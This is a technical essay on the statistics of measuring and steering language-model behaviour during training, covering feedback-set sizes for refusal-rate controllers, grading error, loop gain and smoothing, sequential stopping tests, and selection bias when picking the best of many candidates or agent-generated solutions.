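Language models usually generate answers with some randomness, so a model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. The variance of a score therefore comes partly from the choice of prompts and partly from the randomness in the answers. Averaging K answers per prompt divides only the second part by K. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. If the refusal model always refuses certain prompts and always answers the rest, extra answers don't reduce the variance at all. Five answers to each of 200 prompts count as 200 observations, one average per prompt, not as 1,000 independent tests.

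A developer can find out how much extra answers would help by running the same checkpoint twice. Let s be the share of prompts on which the two runs differ. For two similar checkpoints, s is also roughly the part of the disagreement rate d that comes from random answers, so with K answers per prompt she can replace d in the sample-size formula by

(d − s) + s/K

With d = 5%, s = 3% and K = 4, the effective rate is 2.75%, and detecting a two-point gain takes about 540 prompts instead of 980. Each checkpoint then requires generating and grading 2,160 answers instead of 980, which is worthwhile when people have to write the prompts.

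Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons the noise from random answers usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. In one example, Wang compared two training runs from the same checkpoint on the same 500 software tasks. The difference between them was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task, and 3.5 when each task's results were averaged over five consecutive checkpoints. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so s is worth measuring separately for refusals. Lowering the temperature, which controls randomness, is not a substitute for averaging because, as Miller shows, it can increase the variation between questions and shift the expected score.

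Repeated answers also reveal prompts that fail only occasionally. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that estimated failure rates started near zero with few answers per prompt and stabilized only after a moderate number. One answer per prompt gives an unbiased average over a large set but little information about any single prompt. A prompt that fails 5% of the time will show no failures in 95% of single attempts and in 36% of runs of 20 attempts.

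The developer has to state which rate she is reporting. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, for which Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and found that four prompts had at least one harmful response. This count can be used to estimate the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

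### Errors in grading and variation between training runs

A judge that misgrades some answers makes changes look smaller. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses answers that people have also labelled to measure a judge's accuracy separately on each of the two kinds of answer. Suppose a judge recognises 98% of refusals but counts 20% of compliant answers as refusals. A real rise in the refusal rate from 90% to 95% appears as a rise from 90.2% to 94.1%. The measured change is 78% of the real one, so for the same disagreement rate the developer needs about 1.6 times as many prompts. Dividing the measured change by 0.78 corrects its size but enlarges the noise by the same factor. The correction assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both models, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises checking for each comparison.

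A paired test can show that one checkpoint is better than another, but the difference may come from a lucky training seed rather than a better setting. Wang compared models that differed only in their seeds and found significant differences more often than sampling error would produce on one benchmark and less often on another.

Suppose that, among models trained with the same share of refusal examples, expected refusal rates have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across seeds. The difference between one run at a 5% share and one at 6% will then have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points from seeds alone, even with unlimited prompts. For an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point effect of changing the share, the developer needs about nine runs at each share.

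### Two experiments with small sets

*RAISE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how the size of a question set affects an automatic search for good settings, such as the number of documents to retrieve, in a system that answers questions using retrieved documents. The sets ranged from 20 to 5,000 questions, and the researchers ran two search algorithms with five random seeds each and 30 trials per run. With 20 questions, the results varied substantially between seeds, especially for one of the algorithms. Stability improved at about 100 to 200 questions, and larger sets brought little further improvement.

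This is encouraging for small feedback sets, but 100 to 200 questions is not a general threshold. The experiment measured how consistent the search results were, and consistent results can still favour the wrong configuration. Some of the remaining variation presumably came from the search algorithms, and adding questions would not remove it. The differences to be detected were also fairly large. In the main experiments on the same dataset, which used 100 questions, the algorithms' average final scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.42. Chen and colleagues treat the small set as a way to screen candidates, not as a replacement for a full evaluation.

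A second experiment shows that a much smaller set can fail to distinguish a helpful change from an apparently harmful one. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) used three copies of a language model, each with its own instructions, to judge whether evidence supported a claim. An automatic procedure rewrote the instructions using 24 development examples. Two of the rewritten versions each got 16 of the 24 right, one more than the original. On 120 held-out examples, the original scored 53.33%, while one rewritten version scored 59.17% and the other 50.83%.

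With 24 examples, the standard error of each score is almost ten points, and a difference must be at least six examples, or 25 points, to be significant in an exact paired test. But sampling error is only part of the explanation, because the procedure had tuned the instructions on those same 24 examples.

The result on the 120 examples is clearer, but not conclusive. The first version was right and the second wrong on all ten examples where they differed. A split this one-sided would occur about once in 500 comparisons between equally good versions. But these two were the best and worst of seven alternatives, which exaggerates the gap. Compared with the original, the first version did better on seven examples and worse on none (p = 0.016, or about 0.11 after correction for the seven alternatives). It showed a similar gain, of five points, on a second set of 120 examples. Repeated runs of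 the original instructions also varied by about 3.3 points, so even 120 examples were few for effects of this size.

### Choosing the number of prompts

The smallest change that the controller must detect largely determines the size of the feedback set.

1. Choose δ, the smallest change that should lead to a different training decision. If the controller would do the same thing at 94% as at 95%, it does not need to detect one point.
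2. Estimate v, the variance per prompt. If the controller compares two checkpoints on the same prompts, v is approximately their disagreement rate d, which the developer can measure on two earlier checkpoints about as far apart in training. If it compares a reading with a fixed goal, v is p(1 − p).
3. Calculate n = 7.85 v/δ², which gives an 80% chance of detecting the change:

| Smallest change | v = 5% | v = 10% | v = 20% |
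|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,900 | 7,900 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 980 | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| 4 points | 250 | 490 | 980 |

4. Multiply n by the design effect if prompts share templates or sources. Where possible, write prompts from new sources instead.
5. If n is more than people can write, sample several answers per prompt and recalculate v.
6. If the controller has to choose between settings, measure the spread between seeds and plan enough runs of each setting.
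7. For a failure that must stay below a rate f, use a separate set of at least 3/f prompts of that kind.
8. If the budget fixes n, calculate the smallest change the set can reliably detect, δ = 2.8√(v/n). The developer can then compare checkpoints further apart in training, where the changes are likely to be larger.

The refusal controller compares each reading with a goal of 95%, so v is 0.0475, and detecting a two-point departure from the goal takes about 930 independent prompts. With 200 prompts, the controller can reliably detect a departure of about 4.3 points. If the expected refusal rate fell to 92%, a test at the 5% level with 200 prompts would miss the fall about half the time.

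## How strongly to react to a noisy reading

A set of 200 prompts can reliably detect a difference of about four points from the 95% goal, but the refusal controller reacts to every reading, including those that differ from the goal only by chance. A high gain K corrects real errors quickly, but it also passes more of the sampling error into the training data.

### What the gain does to sampling error

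Let xₜ be the distance of the model's expected refusal rate from the goal, Mₜ − 0.95, and let eₜ be the sampling error of the reading. The controller then sees a discrepancy of xₜ + eₜ. Suppose that each extra percentage point of refusal examples raises the expected refusal rate by b points. The controller changes the share by −K(xₜ + eₜ), which changes the refusal rate by b times as much. With L = Kb, called the *loop gain*, the next distance is

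xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − L(xₜ + eₜ) = (1 − L)xₜ − Leₜ

Each round removes a fraction L of the real distance and adds the same fraction of the sampling error, with its sign reversed. With K = 0.2, the loop gain L is 0.2 if b = 1 and 1 if b = 5.

If every round uses fresh prompts, eₜ is independent of xₜ and their variances add. Let s be the standard deviation of eₜ. In the long run, the variance V of the distance no longer changes from round to round, so

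V = (1 − L)²V + L²s², which gives V = s²L/(2 − L)

For 200 prompts and a refusal rate near 95%, s is about 1.5 points:

| Loop gain L | Long-run wobble, √V (points) | Rounds to bring a 5-point error below 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 3, overshooting each time |

At a loop gain of 1, the controller corrects for the full measured gap, so the model's distance from the target includes the whole error in the latest reading. At 0.2, that distance is a weighted sum of many past measurement errors, which partly cancel. Above 1, every correction overshoots, and at 2 or above the swings grow without limit.

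With a low gain L, the controller corrects errors slowly, which matters most if something keeps pushing the model away from the goal. Suppose the ordinary training data lowers the refusal rate by 0.2 points every round. The controller then settles 0.2/L points below the goal, where its correction each round equals the loss. That gap is 1 point at L = 0.2 and 0.2 points at L = 1.

One compromise is to start with a high gain and reduce it. If L is 1 in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on, the distance after t rounds is minus the plain average of the t sampling errors. Its standard deviation is s/√t, or about 0.5 points after ten rounds. But by then the gain is only 0.1, so the controller responds slowly to any later change.

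To choose K, the developer needs a rough value of b. She could train one model with 3% refusal examples and another with 8%, test each on 200 fresh prompts, and divide the difference in refusal rates by five. Sampling alone gives this estimate a standard error of about 0.44, and variation between training seeds adds to it. If the estimate is 1, a K of 0.2 leaves a wide margin, because the loop becomes unstable only when b reaches 10. The sign of b matters more than its exact size, because if extra refusal examples lower the refusal rate, as one safety dataset did in an earlier example, L is negative and the error grows every round.

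### When the controller reuses the same prompts

Few developers can write 200 new prompts for every round, so they usually reuse the same small feedback set. If the same prompts are hard for successive models, the sampling error is a constant, e. The distance from the target, x, stops changing when x = (1 − L)x − Le, which gives x = −e for any loop gain L between 0 and 2. The reading is then 0.95 + x + e, which is exactly 95%.

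This is the earlier case of prompts that are slightly too easy or too hard. The measured score reaches its goal while the true score stays off by e, typically 1.5 points. A lower gain only delays this, and averaging the readings of ten rounds does not help either. Wang points out that a training curve on fixed questions shows only the randomness in the answers, not the error from the choice of questions. A steady series of 95% readings is therefore not evidence that this error is small.

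How far the assumption holds is something the developer can measure. Wang finds that models with similar overall accuracy also tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. For two checkpoints that refuse the same share p of prompts but disagree on a share d, the correlation between their sampling errors is

r = 1 − d/(2p(1 − p))

With p = 95% and d = 5%, r is 0.47. If a fraction r of the error variance is permanent and the rest is new each round, the long-run variance is s²[r + (1 − r)L/(2 − L)]. Lowering the loop gain L from 1 to 0.2 then reduces the typical error from 1.5 points to 1.1. It would fall to 0.5 if all the error were new each round. The two checkpoints should be several rounds apart, since neighbouring checkpoints may share errors that later models don't make.

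Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, prove a related result for a controller of the same form. Their controller makes an AI agent more cautious after a harmful action and less cautious after a safe one, to hold the average rate of harm at a chosen level. Suppose the noise in the feedback is bounded by σ. If it also has mean zero given everything that has happened so far, it adds a term to their bound on the average harm that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. At 95% confidence, this term is about a quarter of σ after 100 rounds. Without the mean-zero condition, the noise can add up to σ, no matter how many rounds are run.

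A fixed feedback set does not meet the mean-zero condition. The expected error is zero across possible draws of the prompts, but once the set is drawn, every round repeats the same error. Reducing the gain over time does not solve this. In an example from *Second-Moment Stochastic Approximation Methods* (2026), the measurement has a constant error and no random noise, and the controlled quantity starts at exactly the right value. With a gain that shrinks roughly as 1/t, the updates still move it away from that value, eventually by nearly the full measurement error. *Stochastic Recursive Inclusions under Biased Perturbations* (2026) gives general conditions under which a process with persistent bias settles near its goal, though not on it.

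What does help is having more prompts, and there are several ways to spend them. Suppose the developer has 2,000.

- If the controller uses all 2,000 every round, the permanent error is about 0.5 points.
- If it uses 200 new ones in each of ten rounds, with a loop gain of 0.2, the wobble is also about 0.5 points. This takes a tenth of the grading, and no reading depends on prompts that have already influenced the training. But after ten rounds the prompts run out.
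- If it draws 200 at random from the 2,000 every round, it has both errors, or about 0.7 points together, and can continue for longer.

Fixed prompts are still better for paired comparisons of checkpoints, because the permanent part of the error cancels. It makes sense to use one fixed block of prompts to judge whether a checkpoint has changed and fresh prompts to judge whether it has reached 95%.

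### Smoothing, delay and dead bands

A common response to noisy readings is to smooth them. An exponential moving average replaces each reading with zₜ = (1 − a)zₜ₋₁ + ayₜ, so that a small a gives most of the weight to the past. In the refusal controller this achieves surprisingly little, because the share of refusal examples already accumulates all past readings. With fresh prompts, the long-run variance becomes

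V = s²L(2 − a)/(4 − 2a − aL)

When a and L are both 0.2, smoothing reduces the wobble only from 0.51 points to 0.49. It also slows the correction and makes it overshoot. Lowering the gain is simpler and works better.

Smoothing is more useful when the rule computes the setting from scratch using the latest measurements. *GAC* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) controls how much a language model learns from expert examples and how much from reinforcement learning. Its controller calculates a weight from statistics of the current training batches, smooths it, blends it with a planned schedule and limits each change to 0.01. Without the smoothing, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems fell by 1.8 points, and without the limit it fell by 2.5. The effects are fairly large, but they rest on three seeds, and the controller reads no held-out data.

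Averaging can also help with a single decision. In *Signal and Noise* (2025), averaging the scores of neighbouring checkpoints, instead of using only the last checkpoint's score, improved decision accuracy (how often the scores predicted the right ranking of models) by 2.4% on average over 30 tasks. This reduces the noise between training steps but does not reduce any error that all the checkpoints share.

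Smoothing makes the controller act on old information, and so does any other delay, such as when people take a round to grade the answers or a new data mix takes a while to change the model. If the controller acts on the previous round's reading, the rule becomes xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − L(xₜ₋₁ + eₜ₋₁), and the loop is stable only for gains below 1, compared with 2 without the delay. At a loop gain of 0.8, the wobble rises from 1.3 points to 2.5. At 0.2 it rises only from 0.5 to 0.6, which is another reason to prefer a low gain. Overman and Bayati show that a delay of up to D rounds adds only D/t to their bound on the average harm over t rounds. That term shrinks over a long run, but the bound covers only the average, which can be on target while individual models swing widely around it.

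A *dead band* is a range of readings to which the controller does not react. Suppose the controller leaves the share unchanged while the reading is within three points, or about two standard errors, of 95%. For a model exactly on the goal, it then changes the share in about 3% of rounds on fresh prompts, compared with 87% without the band. But if the expected rate falls to 93%, the controller reacts in only about one round in four. The band should therefore be no wider than the departure from the goal that the developer is willing to tolerate.

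A *minimum waiting time* prevents the controller from making a second change before the first has taken effect. It also lets the controller average several readings. Averaging four fresh readings over four rounds halves the standard error, but a harmful change stays in place for those four rounds.

Xu (2026), in *PID-Gated Continual Prompt Adaptation Under Noisy Feedback*, compared three such rules. The controller in these experiments decides when a language model should rewrite the instructions in a prompt. It changes no weights, but it must also choose how strongly to react to a noisy reading. In one task, the correct rule for sorting numbers by colour reversed three times in 120 steps. In another, the model had to track a number that kept changing. The feedback was wrong 10% of the time.

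| When the controller orders a rewrite | Sorting: accuracy | Sorting: model calls | Moving number: error | Moving number: model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After any error above a threshold | 90.2% | 20 | 7.1 | 110 |
| When a decaying sum of errors is large enough | 89.7% | 10 | 6.8 | 53 |
| After an error, then hold for a set time and undo if worse | 83.3% | 7 | 9.8 | 20 |

Accumulating evidence halved the number of calls at about the same accuracy. Holding each rewrite for a fixed time saved more calls but left the model following outdated instructions for longer, which is a problem when the task keeps changing. The wrong feedback in these experiments was random and independent at each step, so accumulating evidence could average it out. The results would probably be worse if the same cases were mislabelled every time.

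### Stopping at the first pass

The decision to stop training is also a reaction to a noisy reading. A model with an expected refusal rate of 93% has a one-in-six chance of reaching 95% on 200 prompts, and that chance grows quickly with repeated tests. If the developer tests the model on fresh prompts up to ten times and stops at the first pass, the chance of a pass is 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 84%. The same is true if she tests ten successive models that all have a rate of 93%. She will then probably announce that the training has reached its goal when nothing has improved.

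Reusing the same prompts lowers the chance of passing at least once. If the sampling error were the same at every reading, the model would pass every time or never, and the chance would stay at one in six. Randomness in the answers and differences between models create further chances to pass, so the real figure is between one in six and 84%.

Raising the threshold reduces false passes, but with a small set it also makes most good models fail. To keep the total risk of a false pass below 5% over ten tests, a model with a true refusal rate of 93% must pass each test at most 0.5% of the time. That requires a threshold of 195 refusals out of 200, which a model with a true rate of 95% would reach only about 6% of the time.

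It is better to treat the first pass as a reason to run a second test. The developer freezes the model and tests it on prompts that have played no part in the run. She does not have to fix their number in advance if she uses a *sequential test*, which is designed for repeated looks at the data. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard version in the 1940s. To decide between 93% and 95%, it works as follows:

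1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. For each prompt the model refuses, multiply the ratio by 0.95/0.93, or about 1.02. For each prompt it answers, multiply by 0.05/0.07, or about 0.71.
3. Accept the model if the ratio reaches 20. Reject it if the ratio falls to 1/5.

If the expected rate is 93% or lower, the ratio has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often the developer checks it. The test wrongly rejects a model with a 95% rate about one time in five. It uses an average of roughly 620 prompts when the rate is 95% and 380 when it is 93%, while a fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 1,000.

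A 93% model now has to pass by luck twice, and its chance of ending the run within ten rounds falls from 84% to at most about 8%. Each confirmation needs new prompts, since a rejection turns the old ones into feedback. The refusal rate at acceptance also tends to be slightly too high, because the test stops when the results look good. The developer should report the score from the blind set.

### Controllers that read held-out losses

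Christensen and colleagues tested different gains in a controller that adjusts image distortion during training. Before each adjustment, the controller averages the losses over five passes through the training data, using 1,000 fixed images for the held-out loss. The researchers changed the goal for the ratio of training loss to held-out loss twice during training and tried three gain coefficients, with seven runs of each. The ratio approached its new goal slowly at a gain of 0.25, moved fairly quickly without large swings at 1, and oscillated strongly at 4. Christensen and colleagues attribute the oscillation to greater sensitivity to random fluctuations, but overshooting from too high a loop gain would look similar, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two.

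They also limit each change in the setting to between 0.005 and 0.1. The upper limit reduces the damage one bad reading can do. The lower limit is the opposite of a dead band, because the setting moves even when the ratio is almost exactly at its target.

Feedback helped most when other training conditions changed. The standard training recipe for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, also blanks out a square in each image. When the researchers shrank the square and then removed it, a method with fixed distortions lost accuracy, while the controller strengthened the other distortions and kept nearly the same accuracy. With the standard recipe, the controller had no advantage, scoring 97.5% against the fixed method's 97.6%.

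The permanent error of the 1,000 images probably did little harm in these experiments, since a wide range of goals for the ratio gave similar accuracy. But if a model is required to reach a refusal rate of 95%, an error of 1.5 points may determine whether it meets the requirement. Christensen and colleagues looked for overfitting to the held-out images and found no significant sign of it. However, their test used 8,000 images and a network with only 568 parameters, so it is weak evidence about larger models steered by 1,000 images.

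The ProxyMix controller in *Dynamic Proxy-Mixing* (Shihab, Afrin and Sharma, 2026) is closer to the refusal example. It addresses forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a language model trains on one subject after another. Every 50 training steps, a small neural network takes the validation loss on each subject so far, along with the change since an earlier reading, and sets how much old data to mix with the new. The network learns to do this on a model with 410 million parameters and is then used unchanged to control the training of one with 8 billion.

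In one sequence, the model trained first on safety data and then on code, creative writing and mathematics. The controller increased the share of safety data when the creative-writing examples began to weaken refusals. At the end, the model refused 81.2% of harmful prompts, compared with 74.8% for the best competing method, excluding the one that learned the controller directly on the large model. It also answered slightly more harmless prompts.

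Shihab and colleagues then tested the controller with worse readings. The figures are averages over five sequences of subjects:

| Condition | Average accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Readings every 50 steps | 66.9% | 8.6 points |
| Readings every 100 steps | 65.8% | 9.5 points |
| Readings every 200 steps | 64.9% | 10.6 points |
| Noisy readings | 64.4% | 11.2 points |
| No information about trends | 64.8% | 10.9 points |

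Adding noise lowered accuracy about as much as removing the trends. This is plausible because a trend is the difference between two readings, and if their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the trend's error is 1.4 times that of a single reading. Taking readings less often also lowered accuracy, so a developer who saves up prompts for fewer, larger tests may lose some of the benefit through delay. Shihab and colleagues do not report how much noise they added or how many validation examples they used, so a developer cannot work out from the experiment how large a set she needs.

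A much smaller set is enough if the controller only has to detect disasters. *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (Or, 2026) uses 16 fixed examples. After each proposed weight update, the controller measures the loss on these examples and compares it with a moving average of earlier accepted values. If the loss exceeds the average by more than a tolerance ε, the controller rejects the update and restores the last accepted weights and optimiser state.

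To test this, Or multiplied the gradients by 300 for ten consecutive steps, in 20 runs with different seeds. Without the controller, the loss on the 16 examples rose sharply and recovered slowly. The controller lowered the peak and sped up the recovery, and rejections were rare outside the ten damaged steps. Sixteen examples were enough because the damage was very large and the controller compared the loss on them only with earlier losses on the same examples, which cancelled most of the permanent error. By contrast, a refusal rate measured on 16 prompts has a standard error of 5.4 percentage points when the true rate is 95%, so it would reveal a fall to 50% but not one to 93%.

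The same rule can miss slow damage. As Or proves, each accepted update keeps the loss within ε of the moving average, but the average itself can rise. If the average gives each new value a weight of 0.1, a loss that grows steadily by less than ε/10 per step never triggers a rejection. After 1,000 such steps, the loss could be almost 100ε higher.

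## Picking the best of many candidates by a noisy score

A hyperparameter search trains many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, whereas a controller adjusts a single setting in response to one reading per round. Picking the highest score exposes the search to the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, because the winner's score is usually high partly through lucky noise. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The general name for this overestimate is *selection bias*.

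### How much of the winner's lead is luck

Suppose the developer trains 20 models on different data mixes and wants to keep the best. Choosing by refusal rate would favour a model that refuses everything, so she adds 200 harmless prompts that resemble her 200 harmful ones and scores each model on the share of the 400 it handles correctly. The models average 90%, and a score of 90% on 400 prompts has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points.

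Let g be the amount by which a model's expected score exceeds the average for such models, and e the sampling error of its reading. The measured lead is d = g + e. Assume that g and e are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances t² and s². The best prediction of g from d is then a straight line through zero, whose slope is the covariance of g and d divided by the variance of d. The covariance is t², since e is independent of g, and the variance is t² + s². So

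E[g | d] = d × t²/(t² + s²)

On average, a model's true lead is a fixed fraction of its measured lead. This also holds for the winner, because once its measured lead is known, the other models' measurements add no information about its true lead.

If t is 1 point and s is 1.5 points, the fraction is 1/(1 + 2.25), or about 0.31. The measured scores have a standard deviation of √3.25, or 1.8 points, and the highest of 20 normal draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's measured score is therefore about 3.4 points above average, while its true score is about 1.0 point above average. The developer sees 93.4% for a model whose expected true score is 91.0%.

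The right value of s depends on the comparison. Models that answer the same prompts share part of their sampling error, and that shared part moves every score equally, so it does not affect which model wins. If they share half of the error variance, the fraction rises to 0.47. Retraining at the winning setting with a new seed lowers the fraction, because the old seed's luck does not carry over and the variance between seeds counts as error. With a spread of 1.5 points between seeds, the fraction falls to 0.18. The winner then scores about 4.4 points above average, and the retrained model will be about 0.8 points above.

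### An inflated report and a worse choice

The noise inflates the winner's reported score, here by a little over two points, and makes the developer miss better models. The best of the 20 is on average 1.9 points above the mean, but the one she chooses is only 1.0 above it, so she loses about 0.8 points. Multiplying every measured lead by 0.31 corrects the inflated score but cannot recover the 0.8 points, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

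The two harms can differ greatly in size. In one of Smith and Winkler's examples, an analyst estimates the values of three options, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, and picks the option with the highest estimate. If the options are equally good, the winning estimate is too high by 0.85 on average, but no choice is worse than another. If the options' true values are 1 apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 and the analyst finds the best option 73% of the time. If they are 3 apart, the overestimate falls to 0.07 and the analyst finds the best option 98% of the time. These overestimates come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, as the original paper gave 0.22 for values 1 apart, less than half the correct figure.

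### When more candidates help

With equal, normally distributed noise, a longer search still helps on average. The table continues the example with t = 1 and s = 1.5, in points above the average model:

| Candidates | Winner's measured lead | Winner's true lead | True lead if 5% of scores are falsely perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
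| 1,000 | 5.8 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

Going from 20 candidates to 100 improves the winner's real quality by about 0.35 points, but it also adds 0.8 points of luck to the winner's score, so the score overstates its quality by more.

This depends on all the scores being equally noisy. Suppose the developer tests ten of the 20 models on 400 prompts and the other ten on only 40. The standard error for the second group is 4.7 points, so the highest score comes from that group more than nine times in ten. The winner is then about 0.4 points better than average, while the best-scoring of the ten models tested on 400 prompts would be about 0.9 points better. If the models tested on 40 prompts were also half a point worse on average, the winner would be no better than a default configuration of average quality.

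Errors do more damage when they are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large ones are relatively common. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that write machine-learning code, where bugs in an agent's evaluation code produced perfect validation scores whatever the data. The last column of the table assumes that each candidate has a 5% chance of such a bug, regardless of its quality. With 20 candidates, there is a 64% chance of at least one false perfect score, in which case the search picks a model that is on average no better than one picked at random. With 100 candidates, the chance is over 99%, and the search gains almost nothing.

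A higher score always predicts a better model when measurement errors are normally distributed, but when they are heavy-tailed, increases beyond some point mainly predict a measurement error. Inspecting any implausibly good score before accepting the winner is therefore worthwhile, and it takes little work compared with the search.

### How often a search ends up worse than the default

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) measures how often real searches replace a configuration with a worse one. At each point in a search, the *incumbent* is the configuration with the lowest validation error so far. *Overtuning* is the incumbent's true error minus the lowest true error of any incumbent up to that point. The paper estimates true error on separate test data. *Relative overtuning* is overtuning divided by the largest improvement on the default that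 any incumbent had achieved. If the default has a true error of 20%, an early incumbent 15% and the final one 16%, the overtuning is one point and the relative overtuning is 0.2. A final value above 1 means that the search ended with a configuration worse than the default.

In a reanalysis of seven published collections of tuning runs, about 60% of the runs had no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of the possible gain. But in about 10%, the final configuration was worse than the default or the first one tried. These percentages exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning improved the test score by less than 0.001, because the fraction of the gain lost is unstable when the gain is so small. Some of the excluded runs may also have ended below the default, so the 10% figure doesn't apply to all runs. The collections differed widely. One had almost no overtuning, while two had it in more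 than half of their runs, with more than 15% ending below the default.

Schneider and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each to find out what makes overtuning likely. The odds of any overtuning were 47% lower on datasets of 5,000 examples than on datasets of 500. This difference is not purely an effect of noise, because a larger dataset also gives the models more to train on. The odds were 38% lower with repeated cross-validation, which averages over many divisions of the data, than with a single split into training and validation data. Longer searches raised the odds, but with diminishing effect. The type of model mattered most, since the odds for CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, were five times those for a simple linear model.

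In *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn measured how much selection inflates the winner's validation score. They used Bayesian optimisation, which proposes each new configuration using a statistical model fitted to the scores so far. The validation set had 500 examples for datasets of more than 3,000, and a fifth of the data for smaller ones. After 250 configurations, the winner's validation accuracy exceeded its test accuracy by an average of 3.3 points on 29 datasets with two classes and 2.9 points on 19 with more. On 41 of these 48 datasets, later configurations also had more inflated scores than earlier ones. This additional effect comes from using earlier scores to design new candidates.

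Even so, Bayesian optimisation found configurations that did better on the test data than those from random search, which proposes configurations without looking at earlier scores. Schneider and colleagues likewise found that it made overtuning slightly more common but considerably smaller. A search method can therefore produce badly inflated scores and still choose good configurations, so a drop in its winning scores on new data is not enough reason to abandon it.

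Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, go further and argue that the problem is often mild. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. In each run, they picked the best of 30 configurations once by validation score and once by test score, then compared the test accuracy of the two winners. On the three benchmarks they discuss in most detail, choosing by test score raised the reported accuracy by less than the standard deviation between runs for 20 of 24 architecture-benchmark pairs. On CIFAR-10, the two winners had the same test accuracy in 48% of runs, nearly always because they were the same configuration. The ranking of architectures barely changed when all of them were tuned on the test set.

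This is reassuring for a ranking in which every model had the same chance of a lucky score. A training controller more often compares the winner of a search with a default that it tested once, or with a fixed goal such as 95%, so only the winner's score has benefited from selection. Averaging over many runs reduces the noise but not the bias, even when the bias is smaller than the noise in one run. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that a model tuned on the test set has an advantage over one tuned on validation data.

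### AI agents choosing among their own solutions

AI agents that do machine-learning research face this choice at the end of every run. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, studied agents on 22 tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from past Kaggle competitions. Each agent wrote and improved solutions for up to 24 hours and submitted the one with the highest validation score. Submitting the solution with the highest test score instead would have raised the share of runs that earned a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

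When the agents also used test scores throughout the search, the two with more exploratory search methods did no better than when they used test scores only for the final choice. For the two that always built on their current best solution, the final choice alone accounted for more than 60% of the gap. Most of the loss therefore came from picking the wrong solution at the end, after the search had already found better ones. Choosing by test score among just the top three solutions by validation score gained about 10 points.

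These figures overstate what a better selection rule could achieve, because the highest of many test scores is partly luck and the medal depends on that same score. Selecting solutions by their true expected scores, without information about their luck on the particular test set, would win fewer extra medals than these figures suggest.

Toledo and colleagues described the gap as overfitting. In the follow-up, Hambardzumyan and colleagues traced it mainly to inconsistent evaluation. In the earlier setup, each solution could use its own random data split and its own evaluation code, so some scores were noisier than others and a few were badly wrong. AIRA2 uses one fixed split, with 80% of the labelled data for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final solution. A separate program computes the scores, and the agents never see the held-out labels.

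On 30 competitions, agents without this protocol averaged the 56.8th percentile of the competition rankings after 24 hours and the 56.3rd after 72. Agents with it averaged the 71.8th percentile after 24 hours and the 76.0th after 72. Choosing by test score would have added only about four more percentile points at 24 hours, but this figure is not directly comparable with the earlier gap in medals.

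The comparison changes several things at once, so it does not show how much each contributed. But the separate selection set seems to have mattered little, because choosing on the search data gave nearly the same results. This also suggests that the agents had not memorised the quirks of the search data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect such memorisation could become a problem with more computing power.

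### What the remedies cost

Multiplying the measured leads by t²/(t² + s²) to shrink them takes no extra data, but the developer has to estimate t. She can estimate t² by subtracting s² from the variance of the candidates' readings, but with only 20 candidates the estimate is rough. The variance of the readings is 3.25 on average, with a standard error of about 1, so her estimate of t² could easily be 0 or 2, and the resulting fraction anything from 0 to about 0.5. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods for this kind of adjustment, which can also use data from earlier searches to find a plausible value of t.

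If some scores are noisier than others, shrinkage improves the choice of model as well as the reported score. A score of 98% on 40 prompts shrinks to a lead of about 0.3 points over the 90% average, while a score of 93% on 400 prompts shrinks to a lead of about 0.9 points, so the second model is the better choice. Similarly, Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model that smooths scores across similar configurations, and the developer can choose the configuration with the best smoothed score rather than the best raw score. This works only if similar configurations perform similarly.

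Retesting the finalists requires new prompts. If the developer tests the five leading models on 400 new prompts and ranks each by the average of its two scores, the winner's expected true lead rises from 1.0 points to about 1.2. This takes 2,000 graded answers on top of the first 8,000. Retesting all 20 models instead would take another 8,000 and raise the lead only to about 1.3. The winner's average is still somewhat too high, because she used it to pick the winner. To report an unbiased score, she needs another set of prompts that she uses only on the winner.

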